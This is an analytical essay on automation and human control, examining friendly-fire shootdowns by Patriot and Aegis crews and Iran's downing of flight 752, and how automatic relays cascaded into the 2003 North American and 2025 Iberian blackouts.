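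Training is also harder. Operators must know an automated system better than a manual one, because they have to understand how it produces its results and where it tends to fail. But they get less practice, since the computer does the routine work. The Army's board of inquiry criticized Patriot's training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. Hawley adds that crews trained this way become brittle in the same way as the software, because both handle unanticipated situations poorly.

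Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the official rules. He doubts that training could ever be good enough, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". He observed that the requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on air defense, because developers could claim to meet it by putting "a warm body" at the controls.

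Hawley had already made much of this argument in a 1992 working paper. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. That counts in his favor, although he acknowledges that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of errors will occur than when or how often.

A test of new Patriot software in 2006 also supports him, but less clearly. The Army had planned wide-ranging fixes and added a larger command post, after concluding that two people in a van were no longer enough to run engagements. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common in the test. But the crews hadn't reached their training goals, so the test couldn't show how much of the problem came from the limits of supervision and how much from poor preparation.

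### Experiments on vigilance and automation bias

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) draws on laboratory research for its claims about attention, including findings that even highly motivated people have trouble watching a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it.

The classic experiment is by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the British military in the 1940s. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one small step each second. They had to press a key when it occasionally took a double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. Patriot operators in a war zone work for far longer, typically 12 to 24 hours at a time, according to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*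 (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019).

This result doesn't directly explain the shootdowns, because the crews noticed the symbol on the screen and believed it. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output, fits what happened more closely.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias in 1999. Students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without it. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though it was contradicted by other instruments they had learned were reliable.

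Students in a laboratory have less training than soldiers and much less at stake, so these percentages don't apply to Patriot crews. The students also had instruments that showed the computer was wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only one independent instrument, IFF, and it seemed to support the computer's classification. Automation bias may have made the crew too quick to accept that classification, but even a skeptical crew would have found little on its own equipment to contradict it, apart from the flight path over the next minute.

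Soldiers see the problem somewhat differently. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked as the most harmful, with an average of 6.9. Losing track of the system's mode averaged 4.3, and automation bias averaged 3.0, the second lowest. Most said the Army now warned them about automation bias so often that they wouldn't simply go along with the computer.

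That is weak evidence that the bias is gone, since people judge their own biases poorly, and the soldiers with the most technical knowledge tended to worry more about it. But the top of the ranking fits the F/A-18 shootdown well. As Hawley describes it, the tactical director misjudged what the system would do once the launchers were ready, and an officer who distrusted the computer could have made the same mistake.

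### When a veto is worth having

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense in 2003 "a substantial success". The nine ballistic missiles it engaged were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, didn't break up in flight. But the task was made harder because the batteries had to protect large areas and intercept at high altitude in case the warheads carried chemicals. Central Command told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that the batteries didn't fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

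The board still wanted operators to have more control, and it blamed the encrypted form of IFF as well as the automation. Encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would protect a jet without relying on anyone's judgment in the last minute.

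Hawley accepts automatic mode against large numbers of ballistic missiles. Operators who insist on checking everything in such an attack could be overwhelmed, and he considers too little trust in the automation an error, as well as too much. This is compatible with valuing a human veto, because the value of a veto depends on which aircraft and missiles are in the sky.

Suppose the system wrongly targets F friendly aircraft and correctly targets R missiles. The operator stops a share c of the wrong engagements, but also a share e of the right ones. With W as the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft and M as the cost of letting a missile through, the veto does more good than harm if

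cFW > eRM

An operator who accepts everything has c = 0 and e = 0, so the veto makes no difference. With two friendly aircraft and nine missiles, as in 2003, an operator who stops half of the wrong engagements and 5 percent of the right ones (both figures are invented) would on average save one aircraft and let through about half a missile. With 200 missiles, the same operator would still save one aircraft but let through ten missiles. The operator would probably do worse in a large attack, since there would be less time to examine each track.

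Better information and training can raise c without raising e. Simply ordering crews to be more cautious tends to raise both.

### Taking Patriot out of the fight

Trench Art reports that after the second shootdown, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes. Hawley describes a much broader restriction, in which the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defense, unless one of its controllers specifically authorized it. If Riggs's sources are right that the crews who shot White down still had authority to fire the next day, the restriction didn't reach every battery at once.

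The new rule addressed a real weakness. The crew that shot down the Tornado had lacked the wider picture that an Air Force controller was likely to have, and a controller could have recognized a returning jet. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask for permission and get an answer. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The soldiers whom the batteries were protecting would have suffered if Iraq had fired more missiles, but luckily it didn't.

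A compromise that required outside permission only for aircraft, and let batteries engage missiles on their own, wouldn't have saved either jet, because the computer had classified both as missiles. To catch a classification error, the operator needs, within the response deadline, evidence that doesn't depend on the classification, such as the target's speed or the planned route of a friendly flight.

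Patriot didn't fire again during the invasion. When Hawley wrote about it in 2017, the Air Force still had authority over every Patriot shot.

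## Shootdowns in which people made the decision

In three other shootdowns, people decided to fire without relying on an automatic mode, and they hit two airliners and a friendly jet. The restrictions on Patriot after 2003 reflect the common assumption that a person who must decide on each shot will prevent mistakes a machine would make, but in all three cases the people acted on false information. Aboard one ship the crew misreported correct data, aboard another the equipment had failed without the operators' knowledge, and near Tehran a radar's directions were off by more than 90 degrees.

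### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The Airbus was on a routine flight to Dubai and had left 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after takeoff, Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

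Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's data tapes recorded the aircraft's position, height, speed and IFF replies throughout the flight, so investigators could compare them with what the crew reported at the time or remembered later.

| | Recorded by the ship's computers | Reported or remembered by the crew |
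|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A code that airliners use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Inside the airway, about 3 nautical miles from its center line | Leaving the airway to attack |

The first error came from IFF. Transponders can answer in several modes, some of which only military aircraft use. The airliner answered correctly in a mode that civilian and military aircraft share, but the sailor responsible for identification also saw a brief reply in a military mode. The IFF display covered only one distance at a time, and selecting an aircraft didn't make the display follow it. For almost 90 seconds, it stayed set to the area around Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away. The inquiry concluded that the military reply could have come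 from an aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The ship's central computers never linked that reply to the airliner.

The sailor announced an F-14, and another crew member put that label on the large shared display, which couldn't show height. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him but was mostly occupied with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to keep the other pointed at the boats that books and equipment fell off the desks.

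Reports of the aircraft's height were correct until it was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the other officers informed about aircraft, then began reporting that it was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. The captain's air defense adviser had the correct height on the console in front of him but passed on the false report without looking. He later explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

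Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts information that doesn't fit. The inquiry also considered the simpler possibility that he had called out distances that others took for heights, or had confused the two on his screen. It traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

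Senior officers disagreed about whether these errors changed the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and hadn't answered any warnings. An attacker could also use a civilian code and fly along an airway. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

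Crowe is persuasive about the IFF code, since without it the crew would still have presumed the aircraft was hostile. Crist has the better case on height. Rogers had told headquarters that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but held fire at that distance because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. He decided to fire about a minute and a half later, after the reports of a descent. He was also running out of time by then, so a correct report might not have stopped him.

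The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. An automatic mode couldn't have recognized an airliner, because Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, but it could measure their speed and height. The Airbus was flying at 198 meters per second and at a height of almost 4,000 meters, so it would have been outside both the speed and height limits of the invented doctrine statement for sea-skimming missiles described earlier. The published inquiry doesn't include the ship's real doctrine statements, so the public can't tell what they would have allowed.

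### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against Houthi drones and cruise missiles. Its captain ordered fire on F/A-18s returning to the carrier, which the crew had misidentified as anti-ship cruise missiles. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet, and the crew targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

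Aboard Gettysburg, unlike aboard Vincennes, the equipment for identifying aircraft was failing. IFF had broken down repeatedly in the preceding weeks. Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was also unreliable and went down for about three hours that evening. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators didn't know IFF was malfunctioning. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

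Other sources of information were also limited. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before it fired. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar. People aboard Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which made any new track more suspicious.

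Operators can badly misjudge a threat if they don't know that IFF is down. In an invented example, 100 unidentified objects approach a ship. Twenty are missiles and 80 are friendly jets, and 95 percent of the jets answer a working IFF challenge. All 20 missiles and four of the jets stay silent, so a silent object has an 83 percent chance of being a missile. If the ship's IFF is down, all 100 objects appear silent, and the chance is only 20 percent. An operator who doesn't know about the failure will still put it at 83 percent.

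The investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the problems caused by the broken equipment, and that his decision was "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him. The Washington Times quotes the report as saying "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft were friendly. The Vincennes inquiry, by contrast, found that Rogers had acted prudently on what he was told and recommended no discipline. The public can't fully compare the two judgments, because the Navy blacked out many of the Gettysburg report's conclusions.

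The ship was also poorly integrated with the carrier group. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and hadn't taken part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to insufficient joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people didn't challenge a mistaken decision strongly enough. Better backup would have helped only if someone had known something the captain didn't, such as that IFF was down or that jets were still in the air.

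After the shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF problem extended beyond cruisers. TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing this and other defects in Aegis.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then prepared for a counterattack. The Revolutionary Guards had placed mobile air defense units around Tehran, close to its international airport, which stayed open. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from there at 6:12 a.m., and one of the units shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

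According to Iran, the unit's crew hadn't aligned its radar properly after moving, so its directions were off by 105 degrees. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) finds this plausible. An airliner climbing away from the airport, southeast of the unit, would have appeared to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator mistook Flight 752 for a cruise missile.

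The unit was supposed to get approval from a coordination center before firing. Iran's account gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:55:00 | Controllers clear the airliner to start its engines, after asking the military |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the airliner and classifies it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | The operator sends the target's details to the coordination center, but the message doesn't get through |
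| 06:14:39 | The operator fires without approval |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |

The operator waited only 20 seconds for an answer. Iran's factual report of July 2020, described in The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*, presents the shootdown as a chain of errors, each necessary for the airliner to become a target. Correct radar alignment, a working link or obedience to the approval rule would each have prevented it.

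It is well established that Iranian missiles struck the aircraft, since Iran admitted it and videos show both launches. Much of the rest depends on Iran's own account. Canada's investigators couldn't confirm that the operator ever tried to send the message. They knew of no evidence against the claim that he fired without approval, but they objected to Iran's focus on one operator, arguing that his commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment. Canada wasn't neutral either, since it had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. Still, its criticism is sound, because a check against any airliner on a known route could have revealed the 105-degree error.

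### The losses of 2026

In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait to friendly fire. We can't yet learn much about human judgment from these losses because public accounts conflict on who fired. The first reports blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, while later ones blamed a fighter pilot's error. In December, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses to air defenses.

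On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). An unnamed official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet, but Slayton writes that it was unclear whether they had hit it directly. As of 6 December, Central Command's full investigation was still under way, and the command hadn't explained how the other aircraft's crew came to target the F-16 or whether IFF was working.

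### When human approval is an independent check

A check is independent if it does not rely on the same faulty information as the thing it checks, so its independence depends on the fault. The adviser's console on Vincennes was an independent check on the coordinator's spoken reports, even though both men got their information from the same radar. It would not have caught an error in the radar. On Gettysburg, a second officer reading another screen would have seen the same unidentified tracks.

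| | False information | Who could refuse the shot | Evidence that didn't share the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Reports of a descending F-14 | The captain and the admiral at headquarters | Height on the ship's consoles, and the crew of a nearby frigate |
| Gettysburg | Friendly jets shown as unknown | The captain | The carrier's knowledge of which jets were still out, and the pilots |
| Flight 752 | A direction wrong by 105 degrees | The coordination center | Civilian radar and the flight's military clearance |

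Adding more senior people doesn't make a check independent. Rogers told the regional headquarters in Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and asked for agreement to fire. The admiral agreed, but he couldn't verify the report because he had no usable live data link. The coordinator, the adviser, the captain and the admiral all accepted the F-14 identification, but their agreement was no stronger evidence than the single IFF reading that started it. The mistake then reached the Pentagon. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor.

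The admiral's one useful request was to warn the aircraft before firing. An answer would have been new evidence from outside the ship. But the crew of Vincennes addressed some warnings to an "Iranian F-14" or an "Iranian fighter", and according to the inquiry, the airliner's pilots were probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Their silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility, as is the lack of a signal from a broken transponder.

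The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes, came closer to providing an independent check. Its crew tracked the airliner on their own radar and heard Vincennes call it an F-14, but two of them recognized it as a regular passenger flight. Sides's captain also judged that it was no threat, partly because its course wouldn't bring it close to his ship and it wasn't emitting a fighter's radar signals. Vincennes had taken tactical command of Sides only minutes earlier, so Rogers could have asked for this judgment, but the published timeline doesn't show that it reached him.

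How much an approver can prevent depends on how often separate evidence is available. Suppose an approver catches 90 percent of false identifications when there is separate evidence and none when there isn't. If separate evidence is available in only one case in five, the approver catches 18 percent of all false identifications, and the other 82 percent still lead to a shot. Greater care alone could raise the approver's catch rate to 20 percent at most, while separate evidence in every case would raise it to 90 percent.

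The evidence also has to arrive before the response deadline. A glance at a console takes a second or two, and the Vincennes adviser had time for one. A call to another ship takes longer, but was feasible in the three minutes and 40 seconds between when the captain first became aware of the threat and when he made his decision. The Gettysburg aviators knew their jet was friendly, but the missile was already coming toward them by the time they recognized the danger.

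Near Tehran, the procedures included a suitable check. If Iran's account is right, the coordination system had the flight's details and civilian radar data, neither of which depended on the misaligned unit. The check failed because the operator could fire without it. An approval requirement is reliable only if the operator must hold fire when no answer comes, and preferably the equipment should enforce this. The drawback is that an enemy could stop the unit from firing at real missiles by cutting the link. A remote battery facing a large attack might reasonably accept the risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft instead. But next to an open international airport, where nearly everything that takes off is an airliner, holding fire was the better default, and closing the airspace would have made the choice much easier.

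Human approval can therefore be a good independent check only when the person has separate evidence, enough time to use it and the power to prevent the shot. The check doesn't always need a person. A computer could have compared the coordinator's reports with the recorded height and warned the captain that they disagreed. The Vincennes inquiry recommended that the Navy consider a more modest change, showing height on the large display. It also recommended making the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft automatically, which would have prevented the original error without relying on anyone's judgment.

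### Counting the shots that people didn't take

These cases disprove the claim that human control reliably prevents such errors. They can't show whether people or machines make more of them, because investigators study cases where someone fired at the wrong aircraft, and rarely those where a crew correctly held fire. The Patriot crews who held fire in 2003 are known mainly because a reporter had contacts among them.

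The Vincennes inquiry includes a rare partial count of encounters. From 2 June to 2 July 1988, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, with 125 of the challenges going to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The inquiry mentions no shots at any of them. Vincennes shot down flight 655 the day after the count ended. Taken at face value, that is one wrongful shootdown in about 151 encounters, whereas a collection of accident reports would include only the shootdown. But the challenges may not all have involved a decision about whether to fire, since many of the aircraft may have turned away or answered long before anyone considered shooting.

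A warship's challenge to an aircraft can be dangerous even if no one fires. On 8 June 1988, a British Airways flight approaching Dubai turned as the frigate USS Halyburton instructed and came dangerously close to another airliner. A count of shootdowns would also miss that incident.

Nine airliners left the airport before flight 752 that day. Canada's investigators think the unit that shot down flight 752 probably tracked some of them, and that their directions would have looked wrong as well. If so, the operator or his commanders held fire several times before the shootdown. But Iran says the unit was on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off, in which case it made no decisions about the earlier flights.

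The Gettysburg investigation adds one near miss and one jet that the crew targeted but didn't fire on. Houthi forces had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times since October 2023, but that number doesn't measure how often crews considered firing on a friendly aircraft and decided against it.

A fair comparison of crews and automatic modes would need records of every occasion when either could have fired, including those when it wrongly held fire. Both would also have to handle similar tracks, because crews tend to use the automatic modes against fast missiles and decide about ambiguous aircraft themselves. No military appears to publish such records. Navies could easily collect some of them, since ships like Vincennes already record their tracks and many of their operators' actions. An exercise could also replay the same recorded tracks to crews and to an automatic mode, and count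 how often each wrongly fired or wrongly held fire.

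## How automatic devices acting separately produced blackouts

Each wrongful shootdown came from the errors of one crew or weapon system. On a power grid, hundreds of devices can follow their settings and still cause a blackout together, because opening one circuit breaker changes the voltage and current that neighboring relays measure. In a cascade, each device acts on its own measurements and pushes the next device past its limit.

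Cascades blacked out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Each blackout affected about 50 million people. Low voltage and heavy current drove the first cascade, and high voltage drove the second.

### When heavy load looks like a fault

On a line in normal use, the impedance that a distance relay measures is

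Z = V²/S

where Z is the reading in ohms, V the line's voltage in kilovolts and S the power flowing through it in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that combines real and reactive power. Real power does the work. Reactive power moves back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields around the equipment.

An overload on a weakened grid lowers the impedance that a relay measures, as a short circuit does, but less sharply. Suppose a 345-kilovolt line has a zone 3 relay (the slow backup for faults on more distant lines) with a reach of 60 ohms. A parallel line with the same settings carries 900 MVA.

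| | First line, normal | First line, overloaded | Second line, after the first trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 345 kV (100%) | 293 kV (85%) | 276 kV (80%) |
| Power flow | 1,200 MVA | 1,500 MVA | 1,650 MVA |
| Relay's reading | 99 Ω | 57 Ω | 46 Ω |

The overload lowers the impedance measured on the first line to 57 ohms, which is inside zone 3, so the relay trips even though there is no short circuit. If half of the line's 1,500 MVA then moves to the second line and the voltage falls further, the second relay measures 46 ohms and trips too.

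The zone 3 delay doesn't prevent this, because an overload can last many minutes and no other relay clears it, so the timer runs out.

Real relays also measure the angle between voltage and current, which usually separates load from faults better than this example suggests. Heavy reactive flow makes the difference in angle between load and faults smaller.

### From Ohio to New York, 2003

From 15:05 on 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in northeast Ohio sagged into trees and tripped on real short circuits. Their power moved to the remaining lines, including Sammis–Star. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) identifies the loss of Sammis–Star as the event that set off the wider cascade. Sammis–Star had no fault, but its flow was above its emergency rating, its voltage was low, and its reactive flow was almost ten times what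 it had been earlier in the day.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star trips on zone 3, cutting the 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the southeast |
| 16:08:59 | A line in central Ohio trips on a real fault, recloses, and trips again partly on zone 3 |
| 16:09:06 | The East Lima–Fostoria Central line trips on zone 3 with voltage at 80 percent, and flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumps from 200 to 2,300 megawatts |
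| 16:10:36 to 16:10:38 | Lines across Michigan trip, cutting Detroit off from power stations to the west |
| 16:10:38.6 | The last 345-kilovolt line between northern Ohio and Pennsylvania trips on zone 3 |
| 16:10:39 | Power surges around Lake Erie, with 3,700 megawatts flowing from Ontario into Michigan |
| 16:10:45 | The northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 16:10:46 to 16:12 | The separated area breaks into islands, most of which black out |

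After the Sammis–Star line tripped, zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays with a similarly long reach, tripped another thirteen important lines in under five minutes. The relays all operated according to their settings. The task force called them the "common mode of failure" that sped up the cascade. This was a common-cause failure because the relays, though separate devices on separate lines, shared a way of setting zones that left too little room for emergency load.

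The overloaded lines could have stayed in service longer. One smaller Ohio line carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. The task force thought that without the zone 2 and 3 trips, the grid might have deteriorated slowly for 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for operators to notice and disconnect some customers. That is plausible, but the extra time would have helped only if operators had used it, and FirstEnergy, the utility in northeast Ohio, had made no attempt to disconnect customers during the previous hour. Once Sammis–Star had tripped, the cascade "would have been difficult or impossible to stop" with the protection then installed, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, NERC's investigation.

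Line length helped determine where the grid split. A relay's zone 1 has no timer and covers most of the relay's own line, so it reaches further in ohms on a long line. At 0.4 ohms per kilometer and 80 percent coverage, zone 1 would reach 91 ohms on a 285-kilometer line but only 1 ohm on a 3-kilometer one. The power surge tripped two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 285 and 333 kilometers long, almost at once. Many of the ties between New York and Ontario were only about 3 kilometers long and held longer. The trips along New York's southern border cut off its supply but kept the surge from spreading further into Pennsylvania and beyond.

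### Shedding load, and generators that tripped too early

Automatic load shedding disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest. One type responds to low voltage in a local area, and the other to low frequency, which shows that demand exceeds generation.

In 2003, North American rules required only the second type. The relays typically began disconnecting customers when the frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to 59.3, and disconnected more at each lower step. The last step came just above 57.5 hertz, where generators disconnect to protect their turbines. The relays didn't have to communicate, because engineers had set the thresholds so that customers would be disconnected before generators.

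On 14 August, these relays disconnected roughly 25,000 megawatts of demand, including 10,648 in New York and 7,800 in Ontario, but this wasn't enough in most of the separated area. The task force found that many generators had settings that didn't fit the load-shedding plan. Some would trip when voltage fell to 90 percent, although the investigators saw no reason to set this limit above 80. Each generator that tripped early added to the shortage that load shedding was supposed to correct. By 16:13, at least 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. The investigators couldn't explain many of these trips, because 40 percent of the units' owners gave no useful information about the cause.

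Load shedding did help where supply and demand were already close. Most of New England kept its power, and an electrical island in western New York continued to supply about half of its demand.

Low-voltage load shedding, which Cleveland and Akron lacked, might have prevented the whole cascade. The task force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts there before 16:05:57 could have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts. If every megawatt lost counts the same and the disconnection works, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a blackout exceeds 1,500/61,800, or about 2.4 percent. FirstEnergy's operators would have had to cut off many customers to prevent a blackout they didn't know was coming, which is a good reason to have relays do it.

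### The load test in PRC-023

The American rule that followed requires relay owners to set their relays to allow more emergency load. NERC's board approved the first version, *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008), in February of that year. Owners can choose among 13 criteria for each line. Under the first criterion, the relay must not trip at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal current rating. Engineers check this with the voltage at 85 percent and a 30-degree angle between voltage and current, which makes the reactive flow more than half the real flow.

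If the invented line has a rating equal to its normal current, the test gives

Z = 99 × 0.85/1.5 = 56 Ω

The 60-ohm relay would fail the test, so its owner would have to shorten its reach to less than 56 ohms. The first line would then just barely have stayed in service at the overload reading of 57 ohms. The test does not cover the second line's 46 ohms, but that line would not have received the extra load if the first had stayed in service.

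Shortening a relay's reach reduces its dependability somewhat. One Michigan utility cut the reach of relays involved in the cascade from 88 to 55 ohms. In the earlier example of three lines in a row, a relay with that reach would miss the tree fault at 84 ohms, so the grid would depend more on backup closer to the fault.

The rule took several years to become mandatory. FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved it in March 2010 and ordered NERC to write another standard for power swings, according to FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*. A test against steady load doesn't cover power swings, in which generators speed up and slow down against each other and a relay's reading can briefly enter its zones.

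### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The Iberian blackout began when relays disconnected power plants because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on the panel's conclusions, describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe.

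In the half hour beforehand, power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid in two separate episodes. Operators stopped the swings by cutting exports and connecting more lines, but these steps tended to raise the voltage. At 12:32, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was still below 420 kilovolts. The sequence below combines the briefing with times from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* and details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

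| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar plants cut output or disconnect | 208 MW from the smaller plants |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
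| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the grid collapses | |

The three groups of major trips removed 2,010 megawatts in about 21 seconds. In *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica counts only 834 megawatts in the last group, but estimates from the fall in frequency that the true loss was about 1,150. Net demand on local networks also rose by about 317 megawatts in the first minute, at least partly because rooftop solar systems had switched off. Grid operators couldn't observe most of those systems directly.

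### Why losing generators raised the voltage

Losing a power station often lowers the voltage, because many stations supply reactive power, which keeps voltage up. On that day, many plants in southern Spain were instead absorbing reactive power to hold the voltage down. The transformer near Granada was delivering 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When it tripped, the absorption stopped and the voltage at its substation rose from just under 418 to 424 kilovolts.

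When plants in the south disconnected, the transmission lines that had carried their power north also became less loaded. Lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so this raised the voltage further.

Renewable plants also contributed before they tripped. Most ran at a fixed power factor, as Spanish rules required, so the reactive power they absorbed was proportional to the real power they generated. A plant that generates 100 megawatts and absorbs 30 megavars will absorb only 15 if it halves its output, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb more.

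Conventional power stations were supposed to regulate the voltage, but several absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Red Eléctrica puts much of the blame on them, but it has an interest in doing so, since it decided how many of these stations had to be running that day. The panel, led by two people from grid operators that the blackout hadn't affected, also faulted the stations. But it noted that the rules didn't specify how fast stations had to respond and set no financial penalty for falling short.

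Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but had switched some of them off minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down. Only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Connecting the rest could have kept plants online, but a person had to decide to do it, while automatic devices could disconnect plants within a fraction of a second. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

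### A gap of five kilovolts or less

Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts at times, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they had entered service. Some plants could therefore disconnect just five kilovolts above the highest permitted grid voltage, and others had no margin at all. The single trip near Granada had raised the local voltage by about six kilovolts.

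Red Eléctrica stresses that these figures are the minimum a plant must withstand, and that plants are not required to disconnect when the voltage exceeds them. It argues that owners should normally add a margin of more than 2 percent for measurement errors, or almost 9 kilovolts on a limit of 435 kilovolts. Its newer rules require plants to briefly withstand up to 480 kilovolts.

Some plants tripped before the voltage reached the limits they were required to withstand. The clearest case is the first major trip, near Granada, where the grid was at 417.9 kilovolts. An overvoltage relay there measured the voltage on the transformer's 220-kilovolt side. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's adjustable winding was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier, so the voltage on the plants' side became too high while the grid's was still normal. A solar plant in Cáceres tripped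 at a voltage that, by its owner's figures, was below the 253 kilovolts that plants on the 220-kilovolt grid must withstand for an hour.

The evidence for Badajoz is weaker. Red Eléctrica calls the trips there inappropriate because it believes the voltage was within limits, but it had no precise measurements from either substation. The panel's earlier factual report gave 435.4 kilovolts for one substation, but the loss of the plants may already have affected that reading. Red Eléctrica also faults the largest trip in the last group, which removed 550 megawatts in Seville.

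In its final report, the panel found a wider pattern of settings that didn't meet the rules. Some relays tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief rise in voltage pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements.

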